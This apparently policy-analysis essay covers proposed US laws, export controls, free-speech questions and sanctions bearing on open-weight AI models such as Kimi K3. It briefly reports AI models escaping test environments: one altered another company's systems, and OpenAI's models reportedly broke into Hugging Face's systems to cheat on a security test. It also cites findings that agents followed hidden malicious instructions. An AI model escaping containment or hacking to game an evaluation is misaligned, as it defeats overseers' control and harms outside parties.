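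Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, omits SB 1047's shutdown duty and its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### The voluntary framework of 2026

The federal government now reviews some models before release under a framework that is officially voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration has since used export controls against one developer and asked another to limit a release, so companies have good reason to cooperate. The framework is unpublished,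 and Conner says it is an open question which models it covers.

The US government's AI risk review apparently doesn't cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for their alleged training on the outputs of American closed models. The campaign defended open models in general, and the administration seems to have left them out of its safety reviews as well.

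An outside testing company set up a security test of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 wrongly, which let the model get onto the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the reports about the exclusion are right, the government could examine a closed version before release but would not ask to examine an open one, which Meta could not recall after publishing the weights. MacCarthy argues that reviews should cover both open and closed models.

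Excluding open models has a practical advantage for the administration, since many of the strongest ones come from China, and a framework that depends on pressure from Washington has little influence over Chinese developers. This doesn't explain why the framework also excludes American open models.

In early December 2026, the White House's SI Force, a new task force on AI, also gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

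### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Congress is considering three major bills that would replace this arrangement with law. The first to appear was the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, but the details below are from the July text.

The bill contains no exemption for open-weight models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing weights. Access for testing doesn't count as deployment, so a developer could give evaluators the weights before publishing them. The bill also lists releasing an existing model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that already sells access to a closed model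 might therefore need a new report before it publishes the weights.

The duties depend on the developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also register, publish a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
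| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

A developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to reach a higher level. This favours companies that give their models away. A start-up could spend $2 billion on training, publish everything, earn $40 million from support contracts, and avoid the duties of a large developer, even if its model were as dangerous as a closed competitor's.

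The reports would also give officials little warning. A developer may publish its report with the weights, so the government could learn of a dangerous ability too late to act. The outside organisations that assess very large developers could warn officials earlier. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill might not cover K3. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, several times as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results, might add many more operations, but Moonshot hasn't published the figures. The July text lets officials raise the threshold as technology advances but not lower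 it, although developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

It is also unclear how the bill would apply to people who fine-tune open models, though Congress could settle this with one sentence. Computation from the original training run counts towards the threshold, so a start-up's fine-tuned version of a frontier model is probably a frontier model too. But the start-up may not be a frontier developer, because it didn't use that much computation itself.

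The definition of catastrophic risk matters more for open weights than for closed ones. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The bill excludes information that people can already get from sources other than general-purpose AI models, so a developer couldn't dismiss a dangerous answer just because an earlier open model gives the same one. But it counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and an existing open model is publicly available. Lawyers could use these two passages to argue either way about whether a later model with a dangerous ability needs the same caution as the first.

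### Emergency orders and copies already downloaded

The strongest power in the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to particular ways of providing access. For example, the Secretary could forbid a developer to publish a model's weights but let it keep selling access through its own servers.

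The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the risk, without advance notice if there isn't time for it. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making new findings. Anyone who violates an order could have to pay up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

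The order could work well before publication, when it has to stop only one company. After publication it would do much less. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. It also covers versions that someone makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model. But a hospital that has already downloaded the weights and has no dealings with the developer is probably not acting together with it, so the hospital could keep using the weights.

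The July text would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials couldn't use export controls for that purpose. Developers would know which procedure to expect, but officials would lose a tool they can already use.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent organisations to evaluate models. Publishing weights is a release in the ordinary sense, so open-weight developers would also need approval unless the bill's definitions exclude them. The approval requirement would end the exclusion they reportedly have now.

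The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Early access would be useful for open-weight models because evaluators would have months to test them without their safeguards before the planned publication date.

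The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This could be much harsher on an open developer, which can't stop an agent running on a stranger's computer, if the final text covers every copy of a model and not only the copies the developer runs. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" but doesn't mention open weights. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

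Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's largest weakness. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If open models keep improving at their recent pace, they could surpass today's best closed models by then.

### Export law

The Commerce Department can already require licences for exports of technology as well as goods. Emailing a controlled file to a company in Shanghai counts as an export, and giving it to a foreign national in California generally does too. (In June 2026 the department used this law to restrict foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's closed models.) But the regulations generally don't cover published technology, meaning technology that someone has made available to the public without restricting who may pass it on.

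In January 2025 the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. Its rule required a licence to send the weights of the most computation-intensive closed models to many countries. It exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, which makes sense because a foreign buyer gains little from a controlled model if a better one is free. It also exempted published weights, with the strange result that a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a single firm in India, but not to post them online for anyone to download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before most of it was due to take effect.

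Published files don't have to be exempt. Since 2020, the same regulations have covered files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine can use to make the frame of a gun, even if someone posts them online for free. The department could make a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models. It would then be running a licensing system for publication, which would need tests and deadlines just as one created by Congress would.

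Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which are stages that everyone has to pass through and officials can watch. An American company's servers are a chokepoint while it keeps its weights there, but not once the weights are published. Advanced chips may be another, since a buyer can't download them, but controls on chips, like a tax on them, miss models that run on a laptop and also affect harmless uses.

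### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

An American release restriction would face a challenge under the First Amendment to the Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The argument against restrictions has four premises:

1. Computer code is speech.
2. Model weights are like code in the ways that matter.
3. A rule that requires permission to publish speech is a prior restraint, which courts almost never allow.
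4. The danger from open-weight models isn't certain or immediate enough to justify an exception.

The encryption disputes of the 1990s support the first premise. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A panel of federal appeal judges held in 1999 that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

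Opponents mostly attack the second premise. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads 2.8 trillion numbers for what they express. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, took the other side, telling NTIA that weights communicate information to a computer, as object code does. Object code is the form of a program that a machine runs, and people can barely read it either. Researchers do learn from weights by studying them with software. But if communicating with a machine were enough to make something speech, the file a 3D printer uses to make a gun would be speech too.

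A second argument for protection is based on what the model writes. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that people are better off if the government can't decide which outputs they may receive. If so, a rule that stops people from using a model also keeps speech from them. A developer who can't publish the weights could still let people use the model through its own service, but this is a weaker reply for users who want to ask questions without a company watching.

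Even if weights are speech, the third premise may not hold. Courts are stricter about rules aimed at what speech communicates than about rules aimed at what it does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs. A restriction on a model that can break into computer networks by itself looks similar. A restriction on a model that explains how to make a virus is more vulnerable to challenge, because the danger comes from the information it gives the reader.

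The fourth premise is probably true of most open-weight models, so a ban on all of them would be hard to defend in court. The premise is much less convincing for a model that government tests have shown could help someone kill thousands of people. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. An order against an American developer would likewise be harder to justify if a foreign company had already published an equivalent model.

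It is unclear how the courts would rule. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government few legal ways to regulate open-weight models.

### Procedural safeguards in a licensing system

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because if courts later decide that weights are speech, they could strike down an entire system that lacks these protections, perhaps while a dangerous model is awaiting review.

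The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. In other cases the Court has required clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

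For open weights, this might mean that a developer submits its model with test results and the regulator has 30 days to respond. If the regulator doesn't respond in that time, the developer may publish. If the regulator objects, it has to present its evidence to a judge, with secret details heard in a closed hearing, and the weights stay private until the judge rules.

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would meet only part of this standard. They have deadlines, and the Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, but the hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department. Courts couldn't review an order until it became final, which could take 45 days, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The developer would then have to sue, and the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

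The current voluntary framework would do worse if the administration extended it to open weights, because it hasn't been published and developers can't check whether it sets clear standards or deadlines.

A 30-day deadline could make the system less safe, because a regulator that must then either approve a model or go to court may approve one it doesn't yet understand. A longer deadline would make this less likely but would be harder to defend as a brief restraint on speech. The government could avoid much of the problem by starting its tests during training, so that most of the evidence is ready when the developer applies.

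## Restricting the use of models that are already public

As Khawam recounts, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. No order could have switched off Kimi K3 for everyone after Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July. But the US government could still have made K3 harder to download, rent, pay for or use at work.

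### What each measure reaches

| Measure | Whom it binds | Likely legal basis in the US | Use it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown order | Repositories | Commerce Department powers over foreign technology | Existing copies, foreign repositories |
| Hosting ban | American hosts | The same powers | Self-hosting, foreign hosts |
| Trade blacklist (the Entity List) | Anyone who exports to the developer | Export control law | Downloading, hosting and running the model |
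| Sanctions | Americans who deal with the developer | Emergency economic powers | Possibly all use that needs no contract |
| Purchasing ban | Government agencies and their suppliers | A 2018 law on supply-chain security | Other private use |
| Ban on business use | Companies | Commerce Department powers, or a new law | Use at home |
| Official warning | Nobody | None needed | Anyone who ignores it |

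A takedown order would stop the easiest downloads. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts K3's files at 1.56 terabytes, which take about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Anyone who has downloaded the files can upload them elsewhere, and the Chinese repository ModelScope wouldn't have to obey the order. No US statute deals specifically with taking down a model, and Hugging Face could argue that the order violated its freedom of speech. That argument would be stronger than a developer's before publication, because the order would suppress something the public already had.

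A hosting ban has a clearer legal basis. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block transactions in information technology from companies controlled by a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests using this programme, known as ICTS, to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or passing requests on to Chinese developers' APIs. It gives two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force the company to help the country's intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of connected-car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

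The Kaspersky ban cut off updates but didn't penalise people who kept using the software they had. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but model weights don't need them, so a similar ban on Moonshot would leave existing copies of K3 working as well as before.

The government could also set conditions on hosting. In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That would have considerably changed the incentives of hosts such as Microsoft, which says in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves customers to assess the risk. A host facing unlimited liability might drop the models, so a condition this strict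 could work as a ban.

The Entity List is a trade blacklist. Nobody may send a listed organisation American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules without a licence. An American who downloads K3 is importing it, yet press reports often say that listing Moonshot would cut off American access to its models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls this the "puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports". Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is on the list, yet the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built its models into their products. A listing would mainly make it harder for Moonshot to get chips and other American technology, though it might also lead a cautious company's lawyers to advise against K3.

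Sanctions go further because they can forbid Americans to do any business with a company. The Treasury can impose them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the president can invoke after declaring a national emergency. They would clearly stop Americans from paying Moonshot for subscriptions, but they might not stop anyone from using free weights, because the Act has an exception for "informational materials", such as books and films. A Harvard Law Review essay discusses this exception and a similar one for published software in the export rules. In 2020 federal judges relied on the IEEPA exception when they blocked an attempt to ban TikTok under the Act. No court is known to have decided whether model weights qualify.

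The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has already ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It doesn't apply to national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. It also doesn't cover private computers, as Udinmwen notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026).

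The order extends to other companies' products if they were "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies will struggle to find them all. A contractor might sell an agency a document-summarising program without mentioning, or even knowing, that its supplier had fine-tuned a DeepSeek model to do the work.

A ban on business use would have the same problem in every company in the country. The 2019 executive order covers the "use" of foreign technology as well as its sale, so the Commerce Department might not need a new law, but it would need to say which models count as Chinese. The Atlantic Council asks what would happen to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a model that an American start-up had improved and someone else hosted in Europe. The broadest proposal avoids some of these questions by penalising the download itself. *Hawley's AI Bill Proposes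 Jail For Downloading Chinese AI Models* describes a 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, which critics said could criminalise people just for installing DeepSeek's app. The bill has not become law.

Officials can issue a warning without any of these powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, found that agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times more likely than American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. In a second test, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* notes that these results apply only to the versions tested.

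A hobbyist can ignore such findings, but a bank that did so would have to explain why to its regulator. Voluntary guidance can also become compulsory. NIST's advice on protecting sensitive government information is now a condition of defence contracts, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that standards for AI models could become mandatory in the same way.

### Why Kimi K3's licence makes its hosts easier to regulate

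A host can download an ordinary open model without dealing with its developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specialises in export and transaction controls, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government forbid such downloads. According to the newsletter Interconnected, he suggests that a court could treat the download as an exempt transfer of information, and not as a service or other transaction that officials may control. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Harrell also noted that American powers over foreign technology come from several laws and belong to many agencies.

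Moonshot's earlier licence, for Kimi K2, required only that very large services display the model's name. K3's licence instead requires hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud company that resells models is above it.

The agreement gives the government something it can prohibit. Sanctions would cover a contract with Moonshot because it is plainly a way of doing business with the company. The agreement also helps the government use the ICTS programme, because the 2019 order applies to transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest, expressly including an interest through a contract to provide the technology.

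If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a large American host could not keep selling access to K3 without legal risk. Signing or carrying out the agreement that Moonshot's licence requires would violate the sanctions, and selling access without an agreement would violate the licence. The host could bet that a sanctioned Chinese company wouldn't sue in an American court, but few large companies would want to justify that risk to their investors. Officials could start with the seven providers that offered K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter when Moonshot released the weights.

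The same reasoning doesn't apply to a host below the revenue threshold or a hospital that runs K3 for its own staff. Neither needs an agreement, and whether the government could stop them depends on the unsettled question Harrell raised. DeepSeek's permissive licence for R1 doesn't require an agreement from anyone.

Moonshot could also let American hosts use K3 without an agreement. If sanctions made it impossible to collect money from them, Moonshot would lose little and would keep its American users. The government would then have deprived Moonshot of revenue, which may be one of its aims, without necessarily reducing the use of K3.

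### The dispute of July to October 2026

Moonshot's K3, announced on 16 July, beat the leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding, the programming that produces what users see. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) put its cost roughly 40% below theirs. Within days, the debate had shifted from the model's quality to whether Americans should be allowed to use it.

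Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump who had recently joined OpenAI as its head of strategic futures, reacted on X. He guessed that the administration would eventually realise its best strategy was "to create large amounts of regulatory risk" around the use of Chinese open-weight models, according to Business Insider. He also called open models "decelerationist" because he thought they discouraged investment in computing capacity.

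The risk of regulation can change behaviour even if no new rule is made. Suppose a bank would save $200,000 a year by moving its customer service to K3, but would have to spend $5 million to replace K3 quickly if the government banned it. If the bank thinks there is a 5% chance of a ban each year, the expected cost is $250,000 a year, so it stays with a closed model. A start-up that buys K3 through OpenRouter can switch to another model almost immediately, so a ban would cost it much less.

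Ball had phrased this as a prediction, but his employer stood to gain if it came true, and critics read it as a recommendation. He retracted it after the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the investor Martin Casado objected, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026). On 19 July, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

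The next day, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had already tried to restrict Chinese models in 2025. Officials had considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List, publishing a security warning, making hosts liable for breaches, and writing supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four ideas, but some of them had since left, and K3 had revived the effort. One source expected purchasing rules, threats and public pressure on American companies, which would be "slower and more durable" than a ban.

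The administration then began to talk about theft. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine prominent Chinese open models and could sanction companies that had stolen from American ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*. The alleged theft was distillation, training a model on the outputs of another. Later that week Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models covertly and on a large scale, but praised ordinary distillation and open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) presents this distinction as a possible basis for acting against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

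Moonshot denied the accusation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also doubted it, because Anthropic had released Fable 5, the supposed source, too recently for it to have mattered much. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Ball himself didn't think distillation could explain K3's performance. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the government was accusing Chinese developers of getting API access by fraud and using smuggled chips, both of which a company could do without publishing its weights.

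### The industry letter and the charge of protectionism

On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 76 signatories at first (Uren, 2026, *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*) and more than 230 by early September, not counting Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). OpenAI, Google and Amazon joined late, and Anthropic didn't sign.

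The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue against prohibition because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for shared computing, data and testing tools.

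The letter never mentions China. It also accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying of closed models, so a company could sign it and still support sanctions on Moonshot. This may help explain how OpenAI could sign while warning policymakers about powerful open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes. Many signatories had a financial interest. Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, for instance, sell access to open models and would lose business under a hosting ban.

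*Regulate, Don't Ban* makes the charge of protectionism most directly. If officials treat Chinese open models as too risky and American ones as safe, it argues, they are using safety as a "smokescreen". Its alternative is to test all capable models in the same way and admit the ones that pass, wherever they come from. (Anthropic's own position, which opposes a general ban on open weights but favours action against distillation by Chinese companies, would in its view end up removing Anthropic's main open competitors.)

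The best reply is that some risks do depend on where a model comes from. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites CAISI's finding that Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. It also cites research by the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the party considers sensitive. A government could reasonably keep such a model out of a power station even if it allowed an equally capable American one. But the risk of criminal misuse wouldn't justify treating the two models differently, since criminals can download either.

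*Regulate, Don't Ban* also recommends that companies take complaints about copying to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property. A complaint would at least require evidence, but the commission probably couldn't block weights, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that its power covers physical articles and not digital files sent over the internet.

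### What the government and Congress did

In early August Axios reported that the White House's new framework for reviewing AI models expressly does not restrict open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models and that the administration was separately negotiating restrictions on their use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed to fear a closed American oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

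By mid-October, the administration still hadn't put any developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Companies took some practical steps instead. Anthropic, for example, limited users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, an ability that had helped people extract its models' reasoning.

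Two announcements the following week looked like the start of wider action. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies for theft of trade secrets. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), an Associated Press report, links the companies to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets. The case had nothing to do with publishing weights. On 20 October DHS published its order against DeepSeek. The order was dated 24 July, the same day as the industry letter, so it was three months old when the public learned of it.

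China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. Its statement, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), describes the order as a ban on Chinese companies' AI products. The order named only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it did not bar federal agencies from using K3.

A bill introduced in Congress in response to the dispute, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would let American labs share information about distillation without breaking antitrust law. Uren thinks this would help them interrupt some attempts sooner. Other pending bills would tighten controls on chips, but neither they nor the information-sharing bill would stop an American from running K3.

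Ball's prediction was therefore half right. Officials created plenty of regulatory risk through leaks, accusations and threats, but by late October they had not restricted private use of any Chinese open model. Supporters of sanctions might not see this as a failure. Another Just Security article argues for escalating from the Entity List to sanctions to change how Chinese developers behave. A credible threat could do that even if every American host kept offering K3.

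### Whom a ban on hosts and businesses would stop

A ban covering both American hosts and American businesses would probably end most ordinary American use of a model as large as K3. Few private users own a server that can run it, and companies with auditors and lawyers mostly obey the law. The ban would be less effective against a 31-billion-parameter model, which an employee can run on a laptop without telling anyone. It would also be less effective if customers could buy access from a foreign host, or if a start-up fine-tuned K3 and sold it under another name.

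Opponents say such a ban would miss the people most likely to do harm. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says a ban would stop only legitimate American users "while bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy compares this argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

The comparison with gun laws works better for servers than for weights. A gun law can gradually make guns scarcer and more expensive for criminals, while a ban on a model can make it harder to run but can't make its files scarce. A fraudster who has no server and can't set one up would have to find a foreign host or settle for a weaker model. A gang that makes millions from ransom payments could rent eight chips for $40 an hour if each cost $5, and the company renting them out would see little more than the computing time used. A foreign intelligence service could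 use its own machines.

A ban could also weaken defences against cyberattacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and said this took hours instead of days. A ban on business use of Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 without hindering the attacker. An exemption for security work would solve this only if companies could use it immediately, since they can't wait for a permit during an attack.

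The value of a ban therefore depends on how many harmful users it stops and what everyone else can use instead. In the earlier invented tax example, a hundred fraudsters do $20 million of damage with a model that brings other people $35 million of benefits. Suppose a ban stops 95% of harmless use but only half of the fraud. It prevents $10 million of damage but loses about $33 million of benefits. If harmless users can get 80% of those lost benefits from another model that is useless for fraud, the loss falls to less than $7 million and the ban is worthwhile.

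It matters much less that criminals escape the ban when the risk comes from ordinary use. If officials fear that K3 writes insecure code for hospitals and power companies, or that American businesses will come to depend on Moonshot, they need to regulate those organizations. A purchasing ban or a rule for critical infrastructure could cover them while leaving other companies free to use the model.

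If officials mainly fear fraud and hacking, they have a good reason to regulate hosts rather than ban them. A host can screen requests, keep records and close accounts. A ban would move some of its customers to closed models, but it would push the most determined ones onto private hardware, where nobody can monitor them or cut them off.

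## Whether restrictions push users toward less regulated models

Displacement is the movement of users or developers from a regulated model to one the rule does not reach, as when a hosting ban sends a company's most determined customers to private hardware. Opponents of restrictions often argue that displacement makes restrictions self-defeating. That is true only if people move to less regulated models, or to less regulated ways of running the same model, and do so much more harm there that total harm rises. Most of the evidence that critics cite concerns only whether people move.

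### Four ways users can move

| From | To | A rule that could cause it | What the government loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Open-weight models | A limit or tax on closed models alone | The developer's safeguards and monitoring |
| Domestic models and hosts | Foreign ones | A ban on hosting a certain model | Power to inspect or penalise the supplier |
| Hosts | Self-hosting | A duty on hosts to check who their customers are | Records of use |
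| Permitted use at work | Hidden use at work | A ban on business use | The employer's knowledge of what staff are doing |

One person can make several of these moves at once. An American programmer who replaces Claude with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on an American host has moved from a closed model to an open one and from an American developer to a Chinese one, but the government can still regulate the host. If the programmer downloads GLM-5.2 instead, there is no host to regulate. (A heavy token tax could have the same effect, because self-hosted tokens would escape it.)

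### When displacement raises total harm

Suppose a rule removes some use of a model, and each unit of that use did harm *hᵣ*. A share *s* of this use moves to less regulated models, where each unit does harm *hᵤ*, and the rest stops. For each unit removed, the rule prevents *hᵣ* of harm and causes *s* × *hᵤ*. Total harm falls only if

*s < hᵣ / hᵤ*

If *hᵣ* is 1 and *hᵤ* is 3, the limit on *s* is one third. Suppose the rule removes 100 units of use that did 100 units of harm. If a fifth of that use moves to less regulated models (*s* = 0.2), those 20 units do 60 units of harm, so total harm falls by 40. If half of it moves (*s* = 0.5), those 50 units do 150 units of harm, so total harm rises by 50 and the government would have done better not to restrict the model.

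The test leaves out people who stay. Suppose hosts handle 1,000 units of use, each causing one unit of harm, and a new duty to screen requests halves that harm. Screening also annoys some customers, so 100 units leave, and half of these move to private hardware. The rule fails the test, since *s* is 0.5. But the 900 units that stay now cause 450 units of harm, and the 50 that moved cause three each, or 150, so total harm falls from 1,000 to 600. A screening rule can therefore reduce total harm even with much more displacement than a ban could, because it also reduces the harm from use that stays with hosts.

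The test also measures only harm, so a restriction can pass it and still be a bad idea if the losses to harmless users outweigh the harm it prevents.

### Ordinary and malicious users

An average value of *s* can be very misleading because a few users do most of the harm. Suppose that 90 of the 100 units removed come from ordinary users who do no harm, and the other 10 come from criminals. Each criminal unit does 10 units of harm on the restricted model and 30 on a less regulated one. The averages are still 1 and 3, but the outcome depends entirely on which users move:

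| Ordinary units that move | Criminal units that move | *s* | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 0.2 | 100 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 100 | 300 |
| 45 | 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 150 |
| 48 | 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 60 |

The one-third limit applies to the share of criminals who switch models. Nearly all the available evidence is on how many businesses or programmers switched, and those figures can't be used to determine the share of criminals who did.

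Ordinary users do some harm, for instance by leaking data or installing insecure code, but switching to a less regulated model doesn't always increase that harm. A nurse who pastes patient records into a personal chatbot account because the hospital has banned its usual service creates a new risk. But if the hospital moves the work to an open model on its own server, the records are probably safer than before. In that case *hᵤ* is below *hᵣ*, the limit is above 1, and no amount of displacement can raise the harm.

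For criminals, the gap between the two kinds of model may be much larger than three to one. If harm were proportional to the share of malicious requests that models answered in NIST's test (94% for DeepSeek's, 8% for the American ones), a rule that drove criminals off the American models would increase harm if more than about 9% of their use moved to the DeepSeek model. The real threshold is probably higher, because a skilled criminal can reword a refused request and a weaker model's answers may be less useful.

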